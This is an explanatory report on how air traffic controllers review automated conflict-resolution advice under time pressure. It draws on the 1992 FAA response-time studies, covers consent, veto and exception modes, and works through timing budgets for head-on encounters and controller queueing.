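# Time pressure and human oversight of automated air traffic control decisions

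## How controllers separate aircraft and where automated advice reaches them

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and moving in an orderly flow, mostly by radioing instructions to pilots from the ground. Computers have helped for decades by tracking aircraft, predicting their paths and warning of danger. Researchers have spent about as long trying to get software to propose the instructions, or even send them. Most such schemes have a person check the software's choice, but the aircraft keep flying during the check, and that person usually has a dozen other aircraft to look after. How useful the check is depends a good deal on how many minutes or seconds the controller has for it, and so on the details of the controller's job.

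### A few minutes in an en-route sector

En-route controllers handle the cruising part of a flight and much of the climb and descent. Each controller or small team works a block of airspace called a sector. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic rule that trainees learn at NATS, the main British air traffic control provider: aircraft in a sector must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Under this rule, called the separation minimum, one aircraft may pass directly over another if the height between them is enough. A conflict is a predicted loss of this minimum, which a controller can prevent by acting in good time.

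In a simple case adapted from Carvell and colleagues, an aircraft has just entered the sector and its pilot wants to climb. A second aircraft is crossing ahead at a level the first has to pass through. The controller sees both as labelled symbols on a radar display and keeps a record, on paper or electronic strips, of the instructions already given. Neither the display nor the strips directly show where the two aircraft will be in six minutes, so the controller has to project both tracks forward, guess how fast the lower aircraft will climb, and notice that the projections meet.

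The controller has at least two reasonable options. One is to let the lower aircraft climb but stop it 1,000 feet below the crossing aircraft, which takes one instruction but leaves the pilot short of the level he wants. The other is to turn the crossing aircraft so that it passes behind and the climb can continue, but this lengthens the crossing aircraft's flight and requires more radio communication. Either option has to fit the rest of the traffic, since a turn that solves this conflict may create another one ten miles further on.

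The controller then gives the instruction, and the pilot repeats it (the readback). The controller listens for a wrong number or for the wrong aircraft answering. The aircraft does not start to turn as soon as the pilot acknowledges the instruction, so the controller has to wait and watch, and adjusts if it turns late or climbs slowly.

Controllers in neighbouring sectors agree a transfer point and level for every aircraft that crosses between them. If a controller stops an aircraft's climb early, it may reach the boundary too low, and someone has to call the next sector to renegotiate. In busy airspace, two controllers commonly share a sector. The radar controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart from minute to minute. The planning controller arranges the entry and exit conditions and looks further ahead, ideally catching some conflicts before the aircraft arrive.

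Trainees on the NATS course learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more. For example, they stop a climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below crossing traffic. If they instead cleared it all the way up and planned to turn the other aircraft later, safety would depend on their remembering to do so and finding a free moment. Instructors marked down experimental software agents that had never lost separation in a test but had not ensured it either. The approved technique leaves some margin for delay, so a late decision wastes fuel or makes an aircraft miss a level before it compromises safety.

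### Why the work does not pause

Controllers have limited time to put off a decision because aircraft cannot stop, so they cannot set a hard case aside as a loan reviewer can. At 480 knots, an ordinary cruising speed over the ground, an airliner covers 8 nautical miles a minute. Two airliners flying head-on at that speed close at 16 miles a minute, so the gap between them shrinks by 5 miles, the separation minimum, in about 19 seconds. A controller can send an aircraft into a holding pattern, but that takes an instruction and a readback, and the controller must still keep the circling aircraft separated from other traffic.

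The radio also limits how quickly a controller can give instructions, because all the aircraft in a sector normally share one voice channel that carries one message at a time. If two people transmit at once, they garble or block each other, and at least one has to start again. A controller who has worked out four good instructions still has to deliver them in turn, each with its readback, while other pilots wait to check in, ask for a different level or report turbulence. The NATS course grades the skill of managing the channel, which includes knowing when to combine instructions in one transmission.

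Data link saves some speaking time by sending instructions as text. The US National Research Council's 1998 study *The Future of Air Traffic Control* describes a controller relaying a computer's suggested clearance (an instruction or permission to a pilot) with a single input. The controller still needs as much time to judge the suggestion before sending it, and the pilot still has to read the message, answer it and fly the manoeuvre.

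### Time layers

Some automated tools help separate aircraft long before a possible collision, and others only shortly before one. The table lists the main layers. For tools that predict conflicts, look-ahead time is how long before the predicted conflict the tool issues its alert or advisory. An alert only reports a problem, whereas an advisory recommends a specific action.

| Layer | How far ahead | What the automation provides | Who can review it, and how far |
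|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic management | Hours, sometimes days or weeks | Forecasts of congestion; suggested routes and departure times | Traffic managers can compare options, consult and refuse |
| Sector planning and conflict probes | Tens of minutes, commonly up to about 20 | Predicted conflicts along planned routes and levels | The planning controller can test another level or route, or leave the problem until it is clearer |
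| Short-term conflict alert | Usually about 2 minutes | A warning that two aircraft are about to lose separation | The radar controller can judge whether the alert is real, but has to do so at once |
| Airborne collision avoidance system | Under a minute | An instruction to the pilots to climb or descend | The pilots respond; the controller has no time to approve or veto it |

The figures are a mix of planning goals, upper limits and typical design values. For traffic management, FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants its newest tool to help it plan hours, days and even weeks ahead. For the short-term alert, the reference entry *Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA)* gives 2 minutes as the usual look-ahead, while the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, gives "up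 to two minutes" for ground-based warnings in general. "Up to" is the safer reading, because an aircraft that turns unexpectedly can leave much less time. Providers also build and tune their own versions of the alert, so warning times vary. The figures for conflict probes and the airborne system are typical design values, which vary with the equipment and, for the airborne system, with altitude.

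The table has a gap between the probe and the alert, from about two to perhaps ten minutes before a predicted loss of separation. The radar controller does most of the ordinary work of separation in this period, and an automated advisory would have to arrive then to replace the controller's own solution. Any earlier, the prediction is often too uncertain to justify moving an aircraft, and any later, the controller has little time to judge whether the advisory is right.

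The 1998 National Research Council study distinguishes automation that gathers and processes information from automation that chooses an action. Computing the time until two aircraft meet from their positions, headings and speeds is information processing. A short-term conflict alert does much of this processing but leaves the controller to find a solution, so a controller reviewing an alert judges whether the conflict exists. A controller reviewing an advisory also has to judge whether the proposed turn or level is a good solution, which requires looking at all the surrounding traffic.

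Some newer alerts act slightly earlier. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes a version that uses data sent from the aircraft, including the level the crew has selected. If a pilot mishears an instruction and selects the wrong level, the software can detect the mismatch before the aircraft begins to climb or descend. It can catch a controller's unsafe clearance in the same way. Software checking a person is roughly the reverse of the arrangement that creates the time problem, in which a person must check the software.

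### Consent, veto and exception

How much a slow or missed check matters depends on what the automation does while it waits. Engineers usually describe the choices with a ten-level scale, which the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) takes from Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. Levels 5, 6 and 7 matter for human approval, and the example of the climbing aircraft and its crossing traffic can illustrate all three. Suppose the software has detected the conflict six minutes ahead and chosen to turn the crossing aircraft behind the climbing one.

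Under management by consent (level 5), the software's proposed turn appears on the controller's screen and reaches the pilot only if the controller approves it. The controller can reject the turn or stop the climb instead.

With a veto window (level 6), the same turn appears with a time limit, say 30 seconds. If the controller does not cancel it within that time, the software sends the instruction by data link.

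Under management by exception (roughly level 7), the software sends the turn immediately and tells the controller it has done so. The controller handles conflicts the software passes on because it cannot solve them, and steps in if something looks wrong. According to the 1997 study, a human at level 7 cannot influence the decision. In a sector, however, the controller can still influence its effects by calling the pilot and reversing the turn. This requires another radio exchange and gives the crew two contradictory instructions within a minute.

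Another pilot may report a medical emergency, leaving the controller too busy to look at the proposed turn. Under consent, the crossing aircraft then carries straight on. If the controller had earlier stopped the other aircraft's climb 1,000 feet below it, the result is some extra fuel burned and perhaps an awkward call to the next sector. If the climb clearance ran through the crossing level, the conflict remains and is now closer. With the veto window, the turn goes out although no person has judged it. The turn may well be a good one, but anyone who looked only at the procedure would conclude that a human had the chance to stop it, which is much weaker assurance than a human having checked it. Management by exception produces the same turn without suggesting that anyone reviewed it first.

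Requiring consent prevents bad advice from taking effect unread, but it makes traffic wait for the controller. A veto window avoids that delay when the controller is slow, but gives less protection against bad advice. Which is better depends on how often the software is wrong, how often the controller is late, and how serious each failure would be in current traffic, so the answer may differ between kinds of decision.

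The 1998 study suggests as a rule of thumb that the more uncertain and risky an action's consequences are, the lower the level of automation should be. Handing an aircraft off to the next controller is predictable and low in risk. A clearance is less predictable and riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. By that reasoning, software could take over handoffs well before it issues instructions to turn or climb on its own.

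The same study lists weaknesses that controllers share with other skilled operators, which raises concerns about every mode. Controllers are poor at noticing rare, unexpected events, which is most of what they must do under management by exception. They are also poor at extrapolating complicated paths through space and time, which they must do to check an advisory under management by consent. However, the study describes them as very effective problem solvers when they have accurate information that stays in view, which is a reason to show them the predicted paths along with the recommended turn. These are expert judgements from the 1990s, and the 1997 study notes that most research on people and automation then came from aircraft cockpits. The judgements are therefore a reason to measure what controllers do with advisories, but a weak basis for predicting the result.

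### Operational tempo

It is hard to judge from traffic counts alone whether a controller can keep up with these checks. Eight aircraft climbing and descending through one another's altitudes may need far more attention than thirty in level flight on parallel routes. Operational tempo, which combines the rate of required decisions with the time allowed for each, is a more useful measure.

Time pressure depends on both the rate of decisions and the time allowed for each. One sector might require ten decisions in ten minutes, with five minutes allowed for each, while another requires four in the same period, with 40 seconds for each. The first has the higher rate, but the controller can choose the order and let some decisions wait. In the second, the controller can keep up if the four decisions arrive separately. If two arrive together, most of the 40 seconds for the second may have passed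 by the time the controller turns to it, which an average over the ten minutes would not show.

Automation can change both how often controllers must make decisions and how much time they have for each. A longer look-ahead gives them more time, but it also makes predictions less certain because winds, climb rates and pilots' reactions vary. The tool is therefore likely to report more conflicts that would have resolved without intervention, and controllers still have to check each one. A tool meant to relieve controllers could thus increase the rate of decisions while allowing more time for each, and trials are needed to determine the net effect.

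The 1997 study rejected hiring more controllers and giving each a smaller sector as a general answer to growing traffic in congested airspace. Smaller sectors can slow the pace of each controller's work, but they also create more boundaries, and the handoffs and agreements at each boundary take time. Extra controllers are also hard to find. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the FAA is still thousands of certified controllers short, and that many of those it has are working mandatory overtime.

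### What is in service in late 2026

Automated separation advice is not in wide use, despite the pressure on staff and airspace. Carvell and colleagues, who work at NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in January 2026 that no system in service anywhere automates the controller's decision-making. They say current tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do about them. The closest system they name is ARGOS, which Eurocontrol, a European agency, is developing. It was still a prototype and ran on hand-built rules of thumb. Their statement is best read as applying to conflicts between aircraft, since tools that sequence arrivals have for years shown controllers how much time a flight should gain or lose. That is a kind of advice, but the controller must still work out how to keep the aircraft apart.

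The biggest deployment since then still leaves controllers responsible for separation. The FAA launched a traffic-management tool called SMART around Washington in September 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that in November the agency announced its extension to all 22 US en-route centres. SMART proposes routes and departure and arrival times, which specialists and then local managers review. The FAA's description of the software as identifying "potential conflicts before they occur" can mislead, because it sounds like the job of a conflict probe. "This is not about automating air traffic control," the head of the company that built SMART said in an interview carried by KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

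There are almost no records of controllers accepting or rejecting automated solutions to conflicts in live traffic. Most of the evidence comes from alerts, which are in daily use but recommend nothing, and from prototypes and simulations, which recommend solutions but put no lives at risk. Most of the software in those studies follows fixed rules. Some of their findings should also apply to newer AI systems, because the speed of the aircraft and the single radio channel stay the same whatever produces the advice. But controllers may need more time to judge advice from a system that has learned its solutions from data. It may propose turns that no controller would have thought of, and these could well take longer to check.

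## How long controllers take to judge automated advice

In the early 1990s the FAA was developing Conflict Resolution Advisory, software that would tell an en-route controller how to solve a conflict. According to Carvell and colleagues, no system in service does this even now. The FAA's software was an addition to the short-term conflict alert. When the alert went off, the software calculated a single solution and showed it as text. To find a turn that would work, it needed an estimate of how far the aircraft would fly before starting to turn, which depended on the total delay from the controller, the radio and the pilot. The FAA sponsored two simulation studies to measure the controller's part of that delay.

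### Eight controllers and 1,411 alerts

For the larger study, reported in *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory*, Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (1992) recruited eight fully qualified volunteer controllers from the Fort Worth en-route centre. Each controller worked alone on simulated versions of sectors on which they were current, in scenarios lasting up to two hours. The scenario writers started from real traffic, made it heavy so that conflicts would occur, and added emergencies and aircraft without a working radio.

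The advice appeared in a list on the radar display, under the call signs of the aircraft in conflict. "R30" beside a call sign meant a right turn of 30 degrees, and an arrow with "290" meant a climb or descent to 29,000 feet. The controller had to check that the manoeuvre would solve the conflict without sending the aircraft into restricted airspace or a thunderstorm, because the program lacked some information that the controller had.

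At each alert, the controllers said over the microphone whether the conflict was real. If it was, they read out the call signs and the advice, and said whether the advice was acceptable. They didn't have to follow it. Timing started when the text appeared and stopped at the first word of approval, such as the "yeah" in "yeah, that will work". The measured time therefore includes noticing, reading and judging the text, plus some reading aloud that live work would not require.

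The controllers received 1,411 alerts in about 68 hours of simulation, but only 156 produced a usable time. The program offered a manoeuvre for 604 of the alerts, and the controllers judged 258 of these, accepting 193 and rejecting 65. The researchers excluded 21 acceptances where the controller issued the same manoeuvre without explicitly evaluating the text, and 16 where a fault delayed the display.

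For the remaining 156, the mean review time was 17.7 seconds and the median was 16. Times ranged from 3 to 71 seconds, and the 95th percentile was 30. Each controller's average was between 14.6 and 20.7 seconds, so one or two slow people do not explain the long times.

The researchers timed only acceptances, because an advisory that the controller rejects never reaches the aircraft and needs no allowance in the program. This is an awkward gap for research on oversight, since the controller's check changes something only when it leads to a rejection. Controllers mostly rejected a manoeuvre because the turn was too small or would create a conflict with a neighbouring aircraft. They might notice a small turn almost at once and take much longer to notice a conflict, but the researchers did not time either kind of rejection.

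The 17.7-second figure comes from scenarios with a workload closer to a worst case than to a normal shift, and the study was too small for the researchers to compare review times at different workloads. The figure is therefore not a typical value for ordinary traffic or a safe upper limit, and researchers can't use these data to estimate the review time in a quiet sector.

### From approval to manoeuvre

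After approving the advice, a controller still has to transmit the instruction, and the pilot has to respond. To estimate this time, Cardosi and colleagues used Cardosi and Boole's 1991 analysis of voice tapes from US en-route centres. In 80 messages telling a pilot to manoeuvre to avoid other traffic, the time from the start of the controller's transmission to the end of the pilot's correct readback averaged 10.9 seconds. The median was 9 seconds, the 95th percentile 22.5 and the maximum 40.

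Adding the average controller and pilot times gives a mean delay of 28.6 seconds. To estimate the slow cases, the researchers added each of the 156 controller times to each of the 80 pilot times and took percentiles of the 12,480 sums. The 95th percentile was 49 seconds, which they gave as the upper limit to expect under the conditions tested. Adding the two separate 95th percentiles would give 52.5 seconds, which is too high because a slow review will seldom coincide with a slow reply.

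That method assumes that the two delays are independent, which they may not be. In a busy sector the controller takes longer to get to the advisory, and pilots may also be slower to answer or more likely to mishear on a crowded channel. Long delays would then coincide more often than the pairing implies. The measurements also leave out any wait for the shared channel to clear, because the controller's time ends at the verdict and the pilot's begins when the controller starts to transmit. For both reasons, the 49-second figure may be too low for the conditions it describes.

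### Speed, accuracy and the prototype

An earlier test of the same idea had produced shorter times. *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* (Cardosi, Warner and colleagues, 1992) reports that three controllers spent a week with the prototype and could use its advice or ignore it. They issued the suggested manoeuvre 16 times in about 300 alerts, too few to give useful timings. The researchers therefore brought in three other controllers for a second week and told them to read out and judge every advisory, as in the later study.

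| | Prototype, week 1 | Prototype, week 2 | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Reading the advice | Optional | Required | Required |
| Alerts | About 300 | 358 | 1,411 |
| Acceptances timed | 14 | 85 | 156 |
| Mean review time | 18.4 seconds | 12.7 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| 95th percentile | Not given | 26 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reading errors, as a share of advisories judged | Not given | 16% | 2% |
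| Alerts the controller never mentioned | Not given | 13% | 26% |

Between the second week of the prototype test and the later study, review times rose from about 13 seconds to 18, while reading errors fell from 16% to 2%. The 16% is a recalculation in the later report, which excludes four errors and divides the rest by the 125 advisories judged. The prototype report gave 24 errors in 358 alerts, or 6.7%. Cardosi and colleagues see a tradeoff between speed and accuracy in the two sets of results, since people who hurry through a reading task usually make more mistakes. They consider the 2% unrealistically low and the 16% much closer to what they would expect for such a complex task.

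Controllers using the prototype made errors that would matter on a live frequency. They read a 40-degree turn as 70 degrees, and once read a right turn as a left turn. They gave the manoeuvre to the wrong aircraft twice. They also misread the call sign eight times and never caught the mistake.

The change from 16% to 2% still cannot be attributed to the five extra seconds alone, because too much else changed between the tests. On the prototype's display, the letter R could mean either a right turn or that only one aircraft had to manoeuvre, which probably caused two of the stranger misreadings. The later display used R only for right turns. Traffic was also harder in the later test, with each controller receiving about 20 alerts an hour instead of 10 and the average complexity rating rising from 3.4 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The counting methods differed too. The later team had video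 of the list, while the earlier team compared the controllers' words with a computer printout. Isolating the effect of time would require a test that varied the time available while keeping the display and traffic constant.

The errors counted were also only reading errors. Neither report assesses whether the turns that controllers accepted would have kept the aircraft apart, so the error counts would not include a controller who read a bad turn correctly and approved it.

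Cardosi and colleagues favour another explanation, alongside accuracy, for the longer times in the later study: controllers gave the text a low priority and read it when they had a moment, despite their instructions. They point out that the mean was the same 18 seconds as in the prototype's first week, when reading was optional. This match is weak evidence because it rests on 14 cases from three people, whose averages were 6, 18 and 24 seconds, and the prototype report warned that the times were too few and too variable to justify comparisons. The share of alerts that controllers never mentioned also doubled, from 13% to 26%, which is better evidence for the explanation.

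If they are right, the advice was on the screen for a good part of the 18 seconds while the controller did something else. A clearer display would shorten the reading time but might do little to shorten the wait before it. The study measured noticing, reading and judging as a single time, so it does not show how long each took.

### A longer allowance leaves fewer solutions

The prototype program allowed 24 seconds between the appearance of the advice and the start of the manoeuvre. In testing, the 95th percentile of the combined delay was 40 seconds, so the later version allowed 40 seconds.

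Waiting longer makes a conflict harder to solve. Suppose two aircraft will lose separation in 90 seconds, and the program tests a 30-degree turn for one of them. At 480 knots, the turned aircraft moves away from its old track at about 4 nautical miles a minute. If it turns after a 24-second allowance, it has 66 seconds to move about 4.4 miles to the side. After a 40-second allowance, it has only 50 seconds and moves about 3.3 miles. These figures ignore the time the aircraft takes to roll into the turn. Some turns that would pass the program's checks with the shorter allowance therefore fail with the longer one. The program can try a bigger turn or a change of level, but sometimes nothing works in time, and the controller sees a message that no resolution is available.

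Controllers reported finding no resolution in 11% of alerts in the prototype's second week and in 28% in the later study. Cardosi and colleagues attribute the increase partly to the longer allowance and partly to a larger number of uncontrolled aircraft. These aircraft were flying by visual rules without a flight plan, and the program often had no resolution to offer for them. The two causes are hard to separate. Uncontrolled aircraft account for 275 of the 396 alerts with no resolution in the later study, and without them the share drops to about 9%, no higher than in the prototype test. The rise from 11% to 28% is therefore not a reliable measure of the longer allowance's effect.

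The computer's log shows worse results than the controllers' reports, because controllers often said nothing. It has no resolution for 746 alerts (53%). In 156 of these, the aircraft had already lost separation or would have lost it before the program could compute a resolution. These cases are the most clearly tied to time, but the prototype report has no matching count for comparison.

The direction of the effect is not disputed, however. The researchers warned that increasing the allowance further would leave even more alerts without a solution. They wanted to give the prototype's 40 seconds heavy weight when choosing the allowance, even though their own data suggested 49. Too short an allowance is also dangerous, because if the program assumes 24 seconds and the aircraft starts to turn after 40, the turn the controller approved may no longer be large enough.

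Slow reviews and empty lists can also reinforce each other. One explanation the researchers give for the slower reviews is that the list so often had no solution that controllers had less reason to look away from the traffic to check it. Slower reviews would justify a longer allowance, which would leave even fewer solutions on the list. A program that waits for a person has to choose solutions that allow for a slow review, even when the person would have been quick.

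### What controllers did with the advice

The controllers in the later study were told to comment on every alert, but they never mentioned 371 of them, or 26%. In another 108, they acknowledged the advice but gave no verdict. For example, one read out a proposed turn and said he would rather climb the aircraft. The two groups make up a third of all alerts. Controllers may still have noticed the conflicts they didn't mention. In the prototype test, observers judged that many of the unmentioned alerts were nuisance alerts, in which separation was already assured, and a controller busy turning an aircraft may not stop to comment.

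The advice stayed on the screen for at most 24 seconds unless the situation changed and the program updated it. After that, a message replaced it, saying that the time for issuing it had run out. The 90th percentile of review time was 27 seconds, so at least one acceptance in ten came more than 24 seconds after the advice first appeared. In those cases the controller either saw an update or was still deciding after the advice had disappeared. In about 5% of alerts the advice vanished or timed out before anyone could read it. The controllers complained that 24 seconds was too short, especially with several conflicts on the list. Showing the same advice for longer would not have helped much, because the aircraft would have moved on from the positions for which the program had calculated it.

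Controllers in the prototype test also complained to Cardosi and colleagues about where the advice appeared. To read the list, they had to look away from the aircraft in conflict, which went against their habits, and then switch their attention back to the traffic. One controller suggested a graphic display instead. A newer tool can draw the proposed turn on the radar picture, which should reduce the reading and looking away, but controllers would still have to search the surrounding traffic.

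Six of the eight controllers in the later study said that they would not use the tool as it stood because it was too unreliable. One said that he would never use it because he would not take his eyes off a conflict to read a list, and one might use it occasionally as a backup. During the study, the tool had no answer for half of the alerts, and a display fault once left the time-out message on the screen for 43 minutes. But some of the controllers' objections would also apply to a better tool. Judging a suggested solution in a crisis takes time that a controller could spend finding one, and if the tool's solution differs from the controller's own, the controller may start to doubt a good plan.

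The controllers' behaviour in the prototype's first week, when they could choose how to use its advice, was consistent with these remarks. They solved conflicts themselves and then looked at the advice if they had time. They told the researchers that they occasionally used a suggested manoeuvre just to see what it would do.

Cardosi and colleagues expected experience with the tool to change how controllers responded to its advice. If the tool proved flawless, controllers would come to trust it and respond faster, especially when an alert caught them without a plan. They would read its advice only out of curiosity or when taken by surprise if it kept producing poor manoeuvres. The researchers also foresaw cases in which controllers would pass on a solution without reading it, because of inexperience, panic, fatigue or overload. The outcome would then depend entirely on the program. Both studies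 used controllers who were new to the tool, so neither could test these predictions. A later FAA simulation by Meyer, Terrace and colleagues evaluated the effects of resolution advisories.

The 1992 times were also for simple advice. Of the 604 advisories that contained a manoeuvre, 521 concerned a single aircraft, and nearly half of those told a climbing or descending aircraft to level off. A controller can hold such a proposal in mind while checking it. If an AI system proposed new paths for four aircraft at once, the controller would have to check those paths against each other and against all other traffic, which would probably take longer than 18 seconds.

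### Later measurements

Researchers can now match large archives of radio recordings with aircraft tracks, but this has improved measurements of pilots' response times more than controllers'. Krauth, Gaume and colleagues explain in *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* that operational data do not reveal when a controller detects a conflict. A recording contains the controller's instruction but doesn't show when the controller began to think about it. Although they worked with recordings from August and September 2025, their review of earlier research still relies on the two 1992 FAA studies for the controller's share of the delay.

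Eye tracking is a somewhat closer measure of noticing. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, 24 participants worked simulated en-route traffic that included an easy conflict between two aircraft. The eight who solved it looked at the pair for an average of 36 seconds in total, compared with 16 seconds for the 16 who didn't. These are cumulative viewing times from a task with no advice to judge, so they can't be compared with the 18 seconds. They also don't prove that looking longer leads to success, because the participants who solved the conflict also intervened more, and a controller has to look at an aircraft to instruct it. In a harder conflict among three aircraft, those who solved it looked for less time on average (69 seconds) than those who failed (82 seconds).

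In their 1992 calculation, Cardosi and colleagues assumed, based on expert opinion and an informal test, that a pilot starts to move the controls by the end of the readback. Newer timings that bear on this assumption come from Lutz, Chatterji and Idris (2022), who compared recorded instructions with aircraft tracks near Los Angeles in *Characterization of Response Times based on Voice Communication and Traffic Surveillance Data*. Pilots began their readbacks an average of about 0.6 seconds after the controller stopped talking. Changes in the aircraft's path appeared about 17 seconds after the end of an instruction for a new heading or altitude, and 25 seconds after the end of one for a new speed.

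These figures do not refute the assumption, because the measurements start and stop at different points. The 17 seconds include the readback, the pilot's action and the aircraft's response, and end only when the track has changed by 2.5 degrees or 100 feet. The instructions were also routine ones to arriving aircraft, and a crew told to turn at once for traffic may well be quicker. As a rough guide to what a controller sees, an 18-second review followed by a 17-second wait makes 35 seconds before the turn shows in the track data, not counting the time taken to speak the instruction. The 1992 average of 28.6 seconds runs only to the end of the readback.

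According to Krauth and colleagues, Wüstenbecker and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a much larger dataset of roughly 830,000 clearances. Aircraft began to manoeuvre after 20 to 21 seconds on average, with a long tail of slow cases. The researchers could use the size of the change to predict fairly well how long a manoeuvre would take once it had begun, but they had much more trouble predicting when it would begin. The start time matters most for a tool that has to calculate a turn in advance.

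Krauth and colleagues singled out turns that aircraft had made to avoid other traffic, which are closer to the 1992 situation than routine instructions are. Their method could link only about two in five transmissions to a particular flight and is not yet ready for large numbers of cases, so they describe a few from upper airspace controlled from Maastricht. In two of them, the aircraft began to turn away 20 and 22 seconds after the instruction. In a third, an Air France flight was about 90 seconds from a planned turn when the controller told it to stay on its heading. The crew only had to carry on, so a slow response would have made no difference until the turn was due.

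## Calculating whether a review fits into the time available

An advisory helps only if the controller finishes checking it while the aircraft still have room to manoeuvre. With measured response times, this becomes a matter of addition. A review fits if

W + R + C + M ≤ L

where

- L is the warning time, from the first appearance of the advisory to the moment the two aircraft would lose separation if nobody acted
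- W is the wait while the controller deals with other tasks
- R is the review time
- C is the time for the message, the readback and the pilot's first movement of the controls
- M is the manoeuvre time, meaning how long before the predicted loss of separation an aircraft must start to turn, climb or descend to keep the minimum.

The time budget is L minus the other four terms. If it is negative, the aircraft lose separation even if nobody makes a mistake. Advice from an AI system changes the budget only if it takes longer to judge, comes at a different time or calls for a different manoeuvre.

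EUROCONTROL (2017) sets much the same condition in its guidelines for the short-term conflict alert. Where the geometry permits, the warning time must cover every step from the controller recognising the alert to the aircraft completing a suitable manoeuvre. But EUROCONTROL measures warning time from the first indication on the screen, so L also includes the seconds before the controller notices the alert. It accepts that some alerts will come too late, partly because a provider may limit the warning time to avoid too many nuisance alerts.

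### Two aircraft head-on

Suppose two airliners are flying towards each other at the same level, each at 480 knots, so the gap closes at 16 nautical miles a minute. An alert appears 120 seconds before they would lose separation, when they are 37 nautical miles apart. The alert includes advice to turn one of them 30 degrees to the right.

If the controller is free, W is zero. R and C together averaged 28.6 seconds in the 1992 measurements, which leaves about 91 seconds for the manoeuvre. If they take 49 seconds, the 95th percentile, 71 seconds remain. If the controller has to handle two other alerts first, at 28.6 seconds each, and R and C take the average time, only about 34 seconds remain.

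Whether 34 seconds is enough depends on how fast an airliner can turn. Erzberger and Heere, in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, point out that software can no longer treat a turn as instantaneous when the loss of separation is less than about two minutes away. They give the turn radius as V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed, g the acceleration of gravity and φ the bank angle. At 480 knots and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is 5.8 nautical miles, more than the separation minimum, and the aircraft needs about 23 seconds to change its heading by 30 degrees. If one aircraft makes this turn in still air while the other flies straight, the turn has to begin about 65 seconds before the predicted loss of separation. The table applies this geometry to each case.

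| Case | Seconds used before the turn | Seconds left | Closest distance after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response | 29 | 91 | 6.8 miles |
| Slow response (95th percentile) | 49 | 71 | 5.4 miles |
| One other alert first | 57 | 63 | 4.8 miles |
| Two other alerts first | 86 | 34 | 2.9 miles |

One alert ahead in the queue is therefore just enough to make this turn fail. The slow response succeeds with 6 seconds to spare, or fewer if the pilot starts the turn later than the 1992 calculation assumes.

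Turning both aircraft to the right at the same time would reduce the time needed to about 30 seconds, which would be short enough for the last case. However, the controller has to speak to the two crews in turn. If the second message takes another 11 seconds, the aircraft pass about 4.8 miles apart, slightly less than the minimum.

A change of level might work better. Descending at an angle of 3 degrees, an aircraft at this speed loses 1,000 feet in about 24 seconds, not counting the time it takes to start down. Climbing at 1.1 degrees, it needs about 64 seconds to gain the same height. In *Required Action Time in Aircraft Conflict Resolution*, Chen (2010) assumes these angles are the limits for airliners in cruise. A prompt descent could therefore fit into the 34 seconds if no other aircraft is below. In *Tactical Conflict Resolution using Vertical Maneuvers in Enroute Airspace*, Paielli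 tested software that uses only vertical manoeuvres for conflicts less than two minutes away. In simulation it resolved 84 of 100 archived operational errors (recorded cases in which controllers had let aircraft get too close). That is encouraging for software that picks the right manoeuvre, but vertical manoeuvres alone did not solve the other 16 cases.

Chen's master's thesis gives less favourable times for turns. It adds up the same steps, with 20 seconds for a human decision, 3 for communication and about 2 for the pilot, and finds the manoeuvre time by simulating each encounter 10,000 times. A head-on conflict required about 150 seconds if one aircraft turned and 100 if both did. Chen measures the time to roughly the closest approach, which in the worked encounter would come 19 seconds after the loss of separation, so the 120-second alert leaves 139 seconds. That is too little time for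 a turn by one aircraft, even if the controller is free, but enough for a turn by both, although Chen allows for only one 3-second message.

The two calculations disagree about the single turn, perhaps partly because Chen's simulated pilots turn gradually onto the new heading and the second aircraft's speed varies by up to 20%. Real crews told to turn immediately for traffic may do so more quickly. But a system designer would be unwise to rely on the 65-second figure, which is for a nearly perfect turn.

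Chen also estimates that software would need 5 seconds for the decision, compared with 20 for a human. Removing the human decision would save 15 seconds of a total between 100 and 150, which is useful but less than the 50-second difference between turning one aircraft and turning both. An earlier start would help more. Across the encounter angles Chen tested, turns required from a fraction of a minute to about 10 minutes. Speed changes required 3 to 14 minutes at angles up to 150 degrees and could not solve a head-on conflict. Chen concludes that predictions should reach at least 5 to 10 minutes ahead, well before the short-term alert.

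For the conflicts that remain, Erzberger and Heere instead propose that software send its solution straight to the aircraft, without the controller's approval, once the time to loss of separation falls below a threshold. The inequality is one way to set this threshold, since below some value of L a review can no longer finish in time. It does not show that the software's turn would be safe.

### Waiting behind other tasks

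The worked encounter simply assumed two alerts ahead in the queue. How often a controller is in that position depends on occupancy, the share of the controller's time that tasks take up. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average:

mean time in system = service time ÷ (1 − occupancy)

The time in system runs from a task's arrival to its completion, and the service time is the average time the controller spends on a task. At 80% occupancy, a new task finds an average of four others waiting or in progress, so its time in system averages five service times. At 50% occupancy, it finds an average of one other task, and its time in system averages two service times.

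With a service time of 28.6 seconds, the mean time in system is 57 seconds at 50% occupancy and 143 seconds at 80%. The latter is longer than the full 120-second warning, even without counting the time the aircraft needs to turn. Going from 50% to 80% occupancy raises the workload by 60%, from about 63 tasks an hour to 101, but each task takes two and a half times as long to complete. At 90%, the mean would be nearly five minutes.

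The formula assumes that one controller handles tasks one at a time, in order of arrival. It also assumes that tasks arrive independently at a steady average rate, that each stays in the queue until the controller handles it, and that task lengths vary widely, following an exponential distribution. Several of these assumptions are wrong for air traffic control, and some of the errors make the result too high while others make it too low.

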